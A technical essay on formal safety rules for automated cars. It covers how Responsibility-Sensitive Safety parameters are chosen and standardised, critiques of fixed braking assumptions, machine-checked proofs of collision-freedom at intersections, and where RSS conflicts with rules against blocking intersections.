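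In the Tempe crash, the turning Honda would have had to allow for a car traveling in the hidden third lane at any speed up to the limit. The Uber Volvo's fault would depend on whether 38 mph was above that limit for a car passing two lanes of stationary cars.

Hidden objects can also leave a crash with no responsible party. Suppose a driver follows another car at a safe distance, the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits the stationary vehicle. The follower is not responsible because it was allowed to assume that the car in front would brake properly for anything ahead, and the car in front is not responsible because it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this gap. They prove that this sequence of events cannot start if everyone complies with the rules, because the car in front would have braked.

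### Choosing the parameters

The theorem holds for any consistent set of parameters, so it does not help in choosing them. A larger b_max covers more of the braking real cars can do but requires longer gaps. The table shows how changing one value in the example affects two cars at 15 m/s. The last column assumes a steady stream of 4.5 m long cars that all keep exactly the minimum distance.

| Parameters | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
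|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 25.7 m | 1,790 |
| Response time 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 38.1 m | 1,270 |
| Front car may brake by 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 1,640 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.75 m | 1,220 |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 15.0 m | 2,770 |

The fourth row uses Bozga and Sifakis's assumption that the vehicle ahead stands still, which reduces the lane's capacity by about a third. The last row shows why automated cars could follow more closely than people do, since their b_min can be higher if they reliably brake harder.

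The parameter b_max also limits how hard a front driver may brake. If a regulator set it at 6 m/s² to improve traffic flow, a driver who braked at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child would be responsible for the resulting rear-end collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes values from a study of recorded driving that match those in the example except for the response time, which is 0.3 s. These values reduce the safe distance at 15 m/s to 20.9 m.

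Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Mobileye expects industry and standards bodies to agree on them, probably with regulators' help. So far the standards bodies have done more. IEEE (2022), an engineers' association, published standard 2846 in April of that year. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider in a set of driving scenarios.

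*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) explains that the assumptions are upper limits on another road user's speed and acceleration, forwards and sideways. A developer who follows the standard therefore needs a limit like b_max but has to find its value elsewhere. The scope statement on the IEEE working group's *WG* page excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

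The working group has since added two documents. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, covers how to choose values for the assumptions and check them. An amendment, 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May 2026 that the approved draft was on sale and the final version would follow in the summer.

The group's eight voting members at that point were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. The companies that build and supply automated cars therefore decide which assumptions a model needs, without a vote from the public bodies that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

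Some public rules contain numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a careful driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the model's values. The driver reacts in 0.75 s, brakes at 4 m/s² in comfort and 6 m/s² at most, and expects the other vehicle to brake at up to 7 m/s². With these values and no acceleration during the response time, the RSS formula gives a minimum safe distance at 15 m/s of 23.3 m with comfortable braking and 13.9 m with full braking. The regulation's sideways check concerns a vehicle ahead that moves into the car's lane, so its driver model has no values for crossing traffic. Mobileye reports that an industry alliance in China has approved a standard (0116-2019) that uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response.

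Another approach is to measure what drivers do. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) counts a situation as foreseeable if it occurs more often than a chosen rate. At a rate of once per ten hours of driving, one version of the method treats a lead vehicle's braking as foreseeable up to an average deceleration of 2.34 m/s². That is far below the 8 m/s² in the example, and a regulator would probably want to cover much rarer events. The method makes the choice of rate explicit, but someone still has to make that choice.

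### When the road changes the numbers

Even a value that is right for one road may be wrong for the next. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) raised this objection to the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, as part of a joint project to validate RSS. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the project. Weast worked at Intel and later chaired the IEEE 2846 group until 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The objection thus came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

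They first found that the formula misses some collisions that happen before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping points. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car only at 5 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 m. During its response time and first second of braking, the rear car gains 2.9 m on the front car. A driver who follows at 2 m therefore satisfies the formula but hits the car ahead.

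Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for a rear car that is faster than the front car after the response time and can also brake harder. The original theorem still holds, because its proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Hasuo states this assumption explicitly and calls it crucial. But a developer who sets the parameters from real brakes could easily violate it without noticing.

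Their main objection is that no car has a fixed b_min. Braking depends on the slope of the road and on the friction between tyre and road, which changes with water, ice, gravel and tyre wear. Brakes also fade when they overheat. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, a car on a 10% downhill slope cannot slow down at all, because gravity pulls it forward as strongly as the tyres hold it back.

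Turning also uses grip, so a turning car cannot brake as hard. A car making a left turn of 12 m radius at 7 m/s needs 4.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay on its curve. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can supply 4.9 m/s² in total, which leaves about 2.7 m/s² for braking. This is less than the 4 m/s² that RSS assumes in the example.

The front car's braking is just as uncertain. Most cars are not built to brake harder than 1 g, but better tyres or upgraded brakes can let some brake harder. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, for example if the leader brakes on a cleared track in the snow while the follower's wheels are on ice beside it.

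A car that always assumed the worst braking conditions would keep an impractically long following distance on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking abilities. The distances ranged from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader that can hardly brake, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader with very good grip. For a typical dry road, with both cars braking somewhere below 1 g, the distance is about 40 m.

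Friction also affects who is responsible. In the crossing example, the driver on the main road was 60 m away and had to brake for the side car. If ice limits the main-road car's braking to 1 m/s², 60 m is far too short for it to stop. The situation then becomes dangerous as soon as the side car passes the last point where it could stop, and the duty to brake falls on the side driver. A court applying RSS would have to establish how slippery the road was before assigning fault, and the side driver would have had to judge the other car's grip from a distance.

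#### Replies and extensions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop the idea by dividing a car's permitted driving conditions into small regions, called micro-ODDs after the "operational design domain" for which a manufacturer approves a car. One region might be flat dry road at 54 to 56 mph, another an icy hill. Each region has strict limits on every parameter, and engineers prove the safe distance for the worst case within those limits. The car estimates which region it is in and keeps the matching distance.

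The formula leaves out probabilities because with them the result would no longer be a proof. The car instead handles uncertainty through its choice of region, which it can base on weather reports, maps and context. Near a bridge in freezing weather, it could switch to the ice region before it detects any ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car could switch to a region that allows for a child appearing.

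This makes the theorem's condition explicit, but the car's safety still depends on whether it guesses the region correctly. Someone has to show how often the guess is wrong, which is the kind of statistical question RSS was meant to avoid. Koopman and colleagues leave the full mathematics of switching between regions to later work. They also name cases that no choice of parameters covers, such as a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the car ahead instantly.

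Later work reduces the drawbacks of caution or extends the conditions the rules cover. Hasuo reviews several extensions. One adds swerving to the proper responses, so a car can accept a shorter gap if it has room to steer around an obstacle. Another, RSS+, adjusts the balance between safety and comfort in advance, so the car seldom needs a harsh response. A third makes the rules tolerate errors in measured positions and object recognition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) pairs a formally verified RSS controller with monitors that check on the road whether the proof still applies, by detecting when the real situation departs from the model.

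Hasuo also describes a way to limit how much must be proved. A complex driving program controls the car while at least one RSS condition holds. When the last one is about to fail, a simple program takes over and carries out the proper response, then hands control back once the condition is restored. The proof needs to cover only the simple program and the switch, so the complex program can be a neural network. This helps only in scenarios that have a written rule. Each rule needs its own proof, and there are a great many scenarios.

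The response time ρ can vary as well. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) of Ulm University studied cars that send part of their computing, such as path planning, to a server over a mobile network. This saves energy but makes ρ longer and less predictable. The researchers add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous.

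Suppose the car responds in 0.5 s with its own computer and in 0.8 s through the server, and needs 0.05 s to switch back to its own computer. With the parameters of the example, a car moving at 15 m/s toward a stopped car needs a safe distance of 47.1 m when it uses the server. Beyond that distance, the server may plan the path. Between 47.1 m and 41.0 m the situation is guarded, so the car keeps using the server but gets its own program ready. At 41.0 m, the safe distance for a response time of 0.55 s (0.5 s plus the time to switch), the car switches back and brakes.

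In simulation the method was safer than earlier ways of deciding when to use a server, and the team also ran it in a test car on real roads. It saves less energy, because the car uses the server less often and keeps a second program on standby. The calculation assumes the three response times are known, so a network delay longer than the assumed 0.8 s would break the guarantee, as would an unexpected patch of ice.

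## Proving that intersection rules prevent collisions

Proving outright that a car will never collide would require equations for everything that affects its path, including its planning software, which may be a neural network, and the decisions of every nearby driver. Nobody has such equations, so researchers prove a weaker statement that doesn't need them.

### A lemma and an assumption

Haydon and colleagues split the claim that no collision happens into two parts:

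- **Conditional safety lemma:** if all vehicles comply with the rules, no collision happens.
- **Compliance assumption:** all vehicles do comply.

Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof. It concerns formulas and simple manoeuvres such as braking, not how a vehicle decides what to do, so it applies equally to a neural network and a human driver, as long as they follow the rules. Evidence for the assumption that vehicles do so has to come from engineering, law enforcement and observation of real traffic.

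For RSS the lemma has a more exact form, because each rule pairs an RSS condition with a proper response. A car that starts the proper response while the condition is true will not collide during that response. Hasuo extends this to a whole drive. A drive complies with a list of proved rules if, at every moment, either one of the conditions is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition was true, and a drive that complies contains no collision.

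The list of rules must include one that fits the situation. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in which the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS software library was supervising it. The library was applying essentially the rule for one car following another.

Drivers depend on one another's compliance for their safety, but the reasoning is not circular because the proofs are inductions over time, like the original RSS proof. If everyone has complied so far, the present situation is safe, and that is all each driver needs to choose a safe next move.

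### A turning car and an oncoming car

Haydon and colleagues prove the lemma for a turn across oncoming traffic. They assume traffic drives on the left, so the ego vehicle turns right. The ego vehicle and an oncoming car both have a green light, and their lanes cross in the collision zone. The proof ignores all other vehicles because they are far away, behind the ego vehicle, or facing a red light.

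The proper response is full braking, in which the ego vehicle keeps its speed for the response time ρ and then brakes at a rate b until it stops. Full braking is not always safe at an intersection, because a car that brakes too late stops in the oncoming lane, which it might have cleared by driving on. The researchers therefore looked for the positions and speeds from which full braking avoids a collision.

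Six small models represent the scene, three for each car. One tracks whether the car is before, in or past the zone, another tracks its speed and whether it is braking, and the third is a clock for the response time. The ego vehicle's clock starts immediately. The oncoming car's clock starts when the ego vehicle enters the zone, because the oncoming driver then has to react. Until that clock reaches ρ, the oncoming car may accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The models follow only the fastest and slowest possible oncoming cars, which together determine when the zone counts as occupied.

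A reader can check each model on its own. A program combines them into one graph, whose nodes are combinations of the six states. In one node, for example, the ego vehicle is braking inside the zone while the oncoming car is still accelerating towards it. Events such as "the ego vehicle enters the zone" connect the nodes.

#### The statement to prove

The statement extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving computer programs correct. It is written

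{A} α {B} : S.

| Part | Meaning | In this proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | Precondition, true at the start | The RSS condition, still unknown |
| α | Program | Both cars' movements while the ego vehicle carries out full braking |
| B | Goal, true at the end | Nothing in particular |
| S | Safety condition, true throughout | The two cars are never in the zone together |

In other applications, the goal can be for the car to reach a particular place. Here the researchers want only safety, so they leave the goal empty and use a computer to find A.

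#### Searching backwards

The program starts from the nodes where the drive can end. It labels every node in which both cars are in the zone "false", because no position or speed is acceptable there. It accepts the nodes in which one car has left the zone, or both have stopped without sharing it. Then it works backwards, labelling each earlier node with the positions and speeds that lead to an acceptable next node. The graph has no loops, so the search reaches the starting node, whose label is the RSS condition.

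An example shows how the distances build up. Take the values the researchers used in their tests: a response time of 0.3 s, braking at 5 m/s² and acceleration of at most 2 m/s². The ego vehicle is 8 m from the zone at 9 m/s. If it brakes fully, it enters the zone after 1.0 s and stops 2.8 m inside it, which the no-stopping rule would forbid. An oncoming car is travelling at 12 m/s. Working backwards, the distance it needs is as follows:

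- When it starts to brake, it has reached 14.7 m/s at worst and needs 21.6 m to stop.
- When the ego vehicle enters the zone, 0.3 s earlier, it needs 25.9 m.
- At the start, another 1.0 s earlier, it needs 39.5 m.

Full braking is safe if the oncoming car is at least 39.5 m from the zone. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 9 m/s and is more than 10.8 m from the zone, full braking stops it before it reaches the zone, so braking is safe wherever the oncoming car is.

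The software is about 1,000 lines long and uses Z3, which checks logical formulas, and Mathematica, which solves the equations of motion. It found the RSS condition in a couple of minutes, after the researchers supplied a few simple facts, such as that the ego vehicle's speed in the zone is not negative.

#### Comparing the condition with simulations

Haydon and colleagues then tested the condition in simulation. Each car started at one of nine distances, from 5 to 45 m from the centre of the zone, and at one of six speeds, from 3 to 18 m/s, which gave 2,916 starting states. They simulated each state with eight accelerations of the oncoming car, from −5 to 2 m/s², or 23,328 simulations in total. They counted a state as unsafe if any of its eight simulations ended in a collision.

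| Starting state | Unsafe | Safe in all eight simulations |
|---|---|---|
| RSS condition true | 0 | 2,296 |
| RSS condition false | 558 | 62 |

The condition was false in 620 states, and 558 of those were unsafe, so using a false result to predict an unsafe state gives a precision of 90%. The condition was false in every unsafe state, so recall is 100%.

The proof predicts perfect recall, so this result mainly shows that the software has no obvious mistake. The test could not reveal an unrealistic assumption, because the simulated cars reacted and braked as the proof assumes. The precision is more informative, because a condition that was always false would also have perfect recall but would be useless for driving. The 62 apparent false alarms may overstate how cautious the condition is, because an oncoming driver with an untested acceleration might still cause a collision.

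Testing alone can miss a dangerous state. In the example, if the oncoming car is 35 m from the zone, only the highest of the eight accelerations leads to a collision. A tester who tried only the other seven would call the state safe. The proof covers every acceleration from the lowest to the highest.

If the RSS condition is false, full braking is not guaranteed to prevent a collision, but the ego vehicle may still be able to accelerate out of the oncoming car's way. Haydon and colleagues propose a catalogue of responses, each with its own condition, so that the car can pick one that is currently safe. They have worked out only the full-braking response for this intersection.

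### Free spaces that do not overlap

Proofs for two cars do not cover dense traffic. Bozga and Sifakis prove safety for any number of vehicles on any road map that meets their assumptions. The vehicles in their proof follow the driving policy with a caution phase, a clearance condition and a progress phase.

The proof gives each vehicle a free space, the stretch of its route from its current position to the nearest of these points:

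- the obstacle it is following, which is the signal or sign during the caution phase and the vehicle ahead during the progress phase
- the point where it would stop if it were driving at the speed limit and braked now
- for each speed-limit sign before that obstacle, the point where it would stop if it passed the sign at the new limit and braked

If the road ahead looks empty, the policy assumes an obstacle at the end of the visible stretch. If the speed limit is 15 m/s and the next vehicle is 50 m ahead, the free space is 33 m long, which is the braking distance from 15 m/s. If the next vehicle is 20 m ahead, the free space is 20 m long.

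A vehicle's situation is safe if it meets two conditions. First, the vehicle's braking distance must fit within its free space. Second, at a junction, the free space must match the phase. During the caution phase, the free space ends at the signal, which the vehicle must not have passed. During the progress phase, the vehicle ahead must be beyond the critical zone, and a version of the clearance condition must still hold for the rest of the crossing.

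#### Why they stay apart

Bozga and Sifakis show that free spaces cannot overlap if every vehicle is in a safe situation. One vehicle cannot be inside another's free space, because the free space ends at the nearest vehicle. The remaining possibility is that two free spaces overlap where their routes meet. Each kind of junction rules this out differently:

- **Yield sign.** A vehicle on the side road commits only if a vehicle on the priority road could still stop before the crossing point from the speed limit. The priority vehicle's free space is never longer than that braking distance, so it ends before the crossing point.
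- **Traffic lights.** Both vehicles must have committed. If one is already in the junction, the other's requirement of an empty junction is false. If neither has entered, both must be able to reach their lines before red, so neither light is red, and the signals never allow that.
- **All-way stop.** Each vehicle would have to have stopped before the other.

The rest of the proof extends this from a single moment to each control step in turn. During a step, each vehicle moves only within its own free space, so no vehicles collide. No vehicle cuts into another's free space, so every vehicle can still stop in time when the step ends. Traffic that is safe at the start therefore stays safe.

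At traffic lights, the proof also relies on the vehicle's predicted time to leave the zone falling by at least one second every second, which it does because the vehicle ahead can only move forward. For example, the 5 m car that commits 45 m before the line needs 4.7 s to clear the zone and has at least 5 s before the cross traffic's green. One second later, it needs at most 3.7 s and has at least 4 s. It therefore always leaves in time, so the theorem guarantees that vehicles obey the conflicting-green rule and don't collide, provided the critical distance includes the vehicle's length.

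#### What each assumption does

Four assumptions about roads and control keep this argument going.

The clearance condition requires junctions and merging points to lie well apart, so in the proof a vehicle never has two of them in view.

A vehicle's view must never shrink, and the vehicle must see the whole junction as it enters. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s with 40 m of visible road, and fog cuts its view to 20 m. The assumed obstacle is now 20 m ahead, but the car needs 33 m to stop.

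Speed limits must not rise towards a junction. With a limit of 15 m/s on the priority road, the 5 m car that accelerates away from a yield sign needs the nearest vehicle on that road to be 100 m away. If the limit rose to 20 m/s just after that point, the priority vehicle could lawfully speed up, and the car would need a gap of 148 m.

The control step must be short enough that a vehicle travels no farther in one step than its braking distance. This is hardest to satisfy at low speeds, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, while the distance covered per step is proportional to the speed itself. A lowest speed limit of 5 km/h gives the 200 ms maximum, while one of 30 km/h would allow steps of 1.2 s.

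Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes a limit b_max on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. This proof doesn't need that limit because it counts only the space up to that vehicle's current position as free, so it holds even if the vehicle stops instantly. The longer gaps this requires reduce lane capacity.

### A signal that waits for the cars

In Bozga and Sifakis's policy, the signal follows set timings and cars must adjust to them. Loos and Platzer's *Safe Intersections* (2011) instead has the signal adapt to the cars. It models two crossing lanes, each with one car and one light, as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a light turning yellow.

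A car may accelerate only if its light is green or it has passed the light. If the light ahead is yellow or red, the car must be braking or standing still. Green may change to yellow at any time, and red may change to green only if both lights are red. Yellow may change to red only if the car has passed the light or its distance d satisfies

d > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

A is the car's greatest acceleration, B its braking rate, and ε the longest time between updates that the car and the light receive about each other. The formula gives the distance the car needs if it accelerates at full power for ε before detecting the yellow and then brakes. Expanded, it is the RSS safe distance behind a stationary car with ε as the response time. With the values used for RSS (0.5 s, 2 m/s² and 4 m/s²), it gives the same 39.75 m at 15 m/s.

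This rule eliminates the dilemma zone. Suppose the light turns yellow when a car is 20 m away at 15 m/s. The car brakes but cannot stop in time, and it passes the light at about 8 m/s. The light can turn red only after that. A real signal would need continual reports of the position and speed of every approaching car. Loos and Platzer note that a fixed yellow long enough for the worst case would avoid this, but it would waste time when the road is empty and make the proof harder.

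Three statements together imply that the two cars never collide: the first car is never at the crossing while its light is red, the same is true of the second car, and at least one light is always red. All three were proved with KeYmaera, a program in which a person and a computer build a proof together.

| Statement | Steps in the proof | Steps by a person |
|---|---|---|
| One lane alone: the car never runs the red | 4,142 | 9 |
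| Two lanes: the first car never runs the red | 178,539 | 443 |
| Two lanes: the second car never runs the red | 170,210 | 378 |
| Two lanes: at least one light is red | 91,112 | 0 |

Adding a second lane made the proof for one car about 43 times longer, although the rule for that car did not change. This is one reason later researchers build their models from small parts and automate the search for proofs.

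Loos and Platzer treat cars and the intersection as points, so a car is out of the way as soon as it passes the light, and the model needs no all-red interval. A real 4.5 m car that passes the line at 8 m/s needs about 3 s to clear a 20 m intersection, during which cross traffic could get a green light. They expected a constant buffer for the size of the car or the lane to fix this, but left it to later work. They also left open whether the cars ever get across, since a light that stays yellow forever satisfies all three statements.

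### Machine-checked proofs of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their RSS theorem on paper. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and found that the theorem was true but parts of the original argument were wrong.

The original argument has a gap when both cars are braking. It rules out a collision during an interval as long as the response time if the front car is ahead at the start and end. But the rear car could start much faster, collide with the front car by running past its position, and brake to a halt before the front car rolls ahead of it again. The same gap exists when the front car accelerates and the rear car brakes.

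Crisafulli and colleagues closed this gap in the argument by proving a stronger claim, that the distance between the cars always stays above d_min. This is the rear car's braking distance at b_min minus the front car's at b_max, or zero if the result is negative, and it changes with the cars' speeds. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with the RSS values used above, d_min is 14.1 m, compared with a safe distance of 25.7 m. Because d_min is never negative, the cars never touch. This part of the proof took 700 lines, and extending it to any number of cars in a lane took about 100 more.

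They also proved that a shorter distance is safe. The RSS formula assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as possible during its response time, but the car can measure its own acceleration. If the rear car is holding a steady speed, the safe distance at 15 m/s falls from 25.7 m to 21.6 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* gives machine-checked proofs in KeYmaera X, a related prover, for cars following each other and for cars heading towards each other in one lane. It also proves that the RSS distances are minimal, meaning that if the starting gap is any smaller, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. This is compatible with the shorter distance that Crisafulli and colleagues found, because the formula is minimal for a rear car that may accelerate fully during its response time, and a car that commits to accelerating less can follow more closely.

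Sideways movement is harder to prove safe because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, whereas along the road a car that has responded stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* does not prove safety for sideways movement. Crisafulli and colleagues did, but needed 64 separate cases, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had presented the extension as straightforward.

Machine checking also makes hidden assumptions explicit. The KeYmaera X proof lists b_min < b_max as a starting condition, which Koopman and colleagues showed a developer could easily violate. Neither set of proofs covers routes that cross, so they do not check the RSS rules on priority. Haydon and colleagues' result concerns crossing routes, but it depends on Z3 and Mathematica being correct as well as on the method.

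A proof about a model must also carry over to the software in the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes a translation from a proved model into Python code that preserves safety, but the translation assumes the computer's rounded numbers are exact. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, could remove the need for this assumption.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each proof needs assumptions about other drivers, perception and the physics of the car.

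| Proof | Other drivers | Perception | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haydon and colleagues | The oncoming driver keeps to the lane and brakes within ρ once the ego vehicle is in the zone | Exact positions and speeds | Both cars brake at the same fixed rate |
| Bozga and Sifakis | Everyone follows the same policies and the speed limits | A correct map of the surroundings and a view that never shrinks | Known braking distance for every speed |
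| Loos and Platzer | Both cars brake for yellow and red | Accurate updates at least every ε, also for the light | Fixed braking rate, instant response, cars without length |
| Crisafulli and colleagues | Everyone follows RSS and stays in lane | Exact positions, speeds and accelerations; no car mistaken for something else | Constant acceleration within each time step, no outside forces |

An obvious objection is that the proofs depend heavily on these assumptions, which can fail when drivers run red lights, sensors miss things or roads get icy. Those are the circumstances in which cars crash at intersections. Bozga and Sifakis's theorem, for example, does not apply to the Tempe crash, because neither car had the full view of the junction that the theorem assumes.

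Haydon and colleagues raise the objection about compliance. They reply that RSS rules are simple and that outsiders can check whether a car follows them, so standards or contracts can require compliance. For pedestrians and others, they assume only mild common-sense rules that law and custom already enforce, such as not jumping onto a highway.

Once an assumption is written down, engineers can also examine it separately. They can measure a car's braking distance on a test track and compare its perception with a more accurate recording. They can also add the simple supervisor that Hasuo describes, so that the car's own compliance hardly depends on its main driving software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) proves that this arrangement is safe.

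They also proved what happens when an assumption fails. In their example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. A first rule guarantees that it gets there without a collision if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a second supervisor switches to the ordinary RSS rule. The car may then miss its stopping place, but it still doesn't collide as long as RSS's weaker assumptions hold. Their example does not involve an intersection, but the same layers could be built for one.

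This reply is convincing for the car's own brakes and software, which its maker controls and can test. It is weaker for other drivers, because their compliance can be measured but no manufacturer can guarantee it, and a monitor detects a violation only once it has begun. A driver approaching a red light at 15 m/s who brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs to start 33 m before the line. If he hasn't, a monitor could raise an alarm 2.2 s before he enters. But a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can still stop from 14 m, so many of these early alarms would be false. It becomes certain that he can't stop only when he is 0.9 s from the line.

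The effects of one violation stay local. Part of Bozga and Sifakis's proof shows that a single vehicle stays safe as long as nobody cuts into its free space, whatever drivers elsewhere are doing. A car can watch for cut-ins with its own sensors, which is far easier than checking that all traffic complies. If someone cuts in, the proof no longer guarantees that the car can avoid a collision.

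## Where occupancy rules and responsibility-sensitive safety disagree

A car that stops for a minute in the middle of an empty intersection breaks the no-stopping rule but complies with RSS, because it endangers nobody. The conflicting-green and no-stopping rules limit where a vehicle may be and when, whereas RSS limits what a driver may do once another road user is too close. A driver in a dangerous situation still complies with RSS if he gives the proper response.

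Checking compliance also requires different evidence. A monitor for the two occupancy rules needs the ego vehicle's track and a log of the signals, while an RSS monitor needs the tracks of both vehicles, the parameter values and the moment when the distance between the vehicles became unsafe.

### Five cases

The table applies both frameworks to the 4.5 m car at the 20 m intersection. The critical zone covers the whole intersection, and the conflicting-green rule exempts oncoming traffic during a permissive turn. The RSS parameters, such as the 0.5 s response time, have the same values as in the earlier RSS examples.

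| Case | Conflicting-green rule | No-stopping rule | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Queue.** The car follows a queue in, the queue stops, and cross traffic gets green | Broken: the car is still in the zone | Broken | Kept: the car stopped safely behind the one ahead, and cross traffic must wait |
| **Emergency stop.** A turning car brakes properly and halts in the oncoming lane | Kept if the car leaves before cross traffic gets green | Broken | Kept: the oncoming driver has room to stop |
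| **Waiting turn.** The car waits in the middle for a gap | Kept during the wait, often broken on leaving | Broken | Kept: the car stays out of the oncoming lane |
| **Late yellow.** The car enters lawfully at 15 m/s and a cross driver sets off early | Kept | Kept | Depends on where both cars are when the cross driver sets off |
| **All-way stop.** Two cars arrive together | Does not apply, as there are no signals | Kept if both wait at the line | Kept if both brake, but nobody gets to go first |

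In the queue case, RSS only requires the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. If the car gets stuck in the intersection, cross traffic must stop for it, as in the stuck-car example that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss. But RSS also lets a cross driver enter the intersection. From a standstill, he needs a safe distance of only about 0.4 m, so he may drive in on green and stop just short of the stuck car's side, where he blocks the next movement. If drivers at all four corners of a city block do this, each queue holds up the next and nobody can move, even though every driver complies with RSS and nobody collides.

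The proof by Haydon and colleagues deals with the emergency stop. Their program rejects only states in which both cars are in the collision zone at once. A separate condition must hold throughout the drive, but they set it to "true", so it excludes nothing. The program therefore accepts a drive that ends with the ego vehicle halted in the oncoming lane.

The proof also assumes that the oncoming driver always brakes within 0.3 s of the ego vehicle's entry into the zone. In the worked example, the ego vehicle stops 2.8 m inside the zone after 2.1 s. If an oncoming car that starts 39.5 m from the zone instead holds 12 m/s, it reaches the zone after 3.3 s and hits the stationary ego vehicle.

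RSS is closer to the law on the waiting turn. The car in the earlier left-turn example waits with its front bumper 1.5 m short of the oncoming lane, more than the 0.4 m that RSS requires. Unless turning drivers are exempt, the no-stopping rule forbids the wait and the conflicting-green rule may forbid the exit.

In the late-yellow case, a car that enters at 15 m/s in the last instant of yellow would clear the zone in 1.6 s, within a 2 s all-red interval. Suppose a cross driver sets off before his green and hits it. At least until the wrecks come to rest in the zone, neither driver has broken an occupancy rule, because no movement has a green light during the all-red interval. The cross driver would break a rule against running a red light, but that rule wouldn't specify what the other driver should do.

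Under responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), who must brake depends on the cars' positions. If the car is already in the cross driver's lane, the cross driver must wait. If the two could still reach the crossing point at the same moment, both must brake. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² after its response time stops in 21.6 m, with its rear still in the zone. A lawful driver then breaks the no-stopping rule because of someone else's mistake.

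Neither framework settles who goes first at an all-way stop. Suppose two cars each stand 5 m from the other's path and start accelerating together at 2 m/s². After 1.3 s they have each covered 1.8 m and can no longer be sure of stopping before the other's path, so RSS requires both to brake. If they hold their speed during the response time, they stop with about 1 m to spare. The distance is then safe again, so both may set off again.

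Bozga and Sifakis suggest a fixed order of entries to break exact ties, but cars also have to measure stopping times. If each car's estimate is off by a tenth of a second, each may calculate that it stopped first. Both then set off, and the RSS duty to brake prevents the crash.

### What each framework would need from the other

RSS and the occupancy rules do not imply each other. The car in the queue case follows RSS but breaks both occupancy rules. A car that crosses on a long green at a steady 15 m/s, 10 m behind another car at the same speed, follows both occupancy rules but breaks RSS, because the safe distance is 25.7 m and the driver isn't braking.

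#### Adding a ban on blocking to RSS

In the notation {A} α {B} : S that Haydon and colleagues use, the goal B applies only at the end, while the safety condition S applies throughout. The ban on standing in the zone therefore belongs in S, as "the ego vehicle is not standing in the zone". If B instead required the ego vehicle to be outside the zone, a car could stand there for ten seconds, leave, and still satisfy B. The conflicting-green rule would also fit in S if the researchers added a model of the signal to their six models of the two cars.

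Adding the ban changes which responses are proper. Suppose the oncoming lane is 3.5 m wide, which makes the zone 8 m long once the car's length is added. A car travelling at 9 m/s needs 10.8 m to stop under full braking. It stops before the zone if it starts braking more than 10.8 m away, and beyond the zone if it starts less than 2.8 m away. Between those distances, full braking stops the car inside the zone, which violates the new condition.

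Driving on is then often the better response. From 8 m away, a car that keeps to 9 m/s clears the zone in 1.8 s. An oncoming car at 12 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers at most 24.5 m in that time. Driving on is safe with a gap of 24.5 m, whereas full braking needs 39.5 m. It also doesn't depend on the oncoming driver braking, but it does require a free exit.

If the exit isn't free, adding the ban creates a conflict within RSS. The existing duties are compatible because they only set upper limits on a car's acceleration, whereas the ban sets a lower limit by requiring the car to keep moving. In the queue case, our car must stop for the car ahead, but the ban forbids stopping.

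Applying the duty before the line, as the clearance condition of Bozga and Sifakis does, resolves the conflict because the duty then only requires the car to slow down or wait. RSS alone doesn't lead to such a test, because a car that enters behind a slow queue puts nobody in danger.

#### Adding a duty to yield to the occupancy rules

A rule that forbids any vehicle to enter the zone while another is in it must exempt drivers who cannot stop in time. A driver waiting at the line can obey the rule by letting the last car clear, but a driver 10 m from the line at 15 m/s cannot stop when somebody runs the red light. To define the exemption, the rule must specify a response time and a braking rate.

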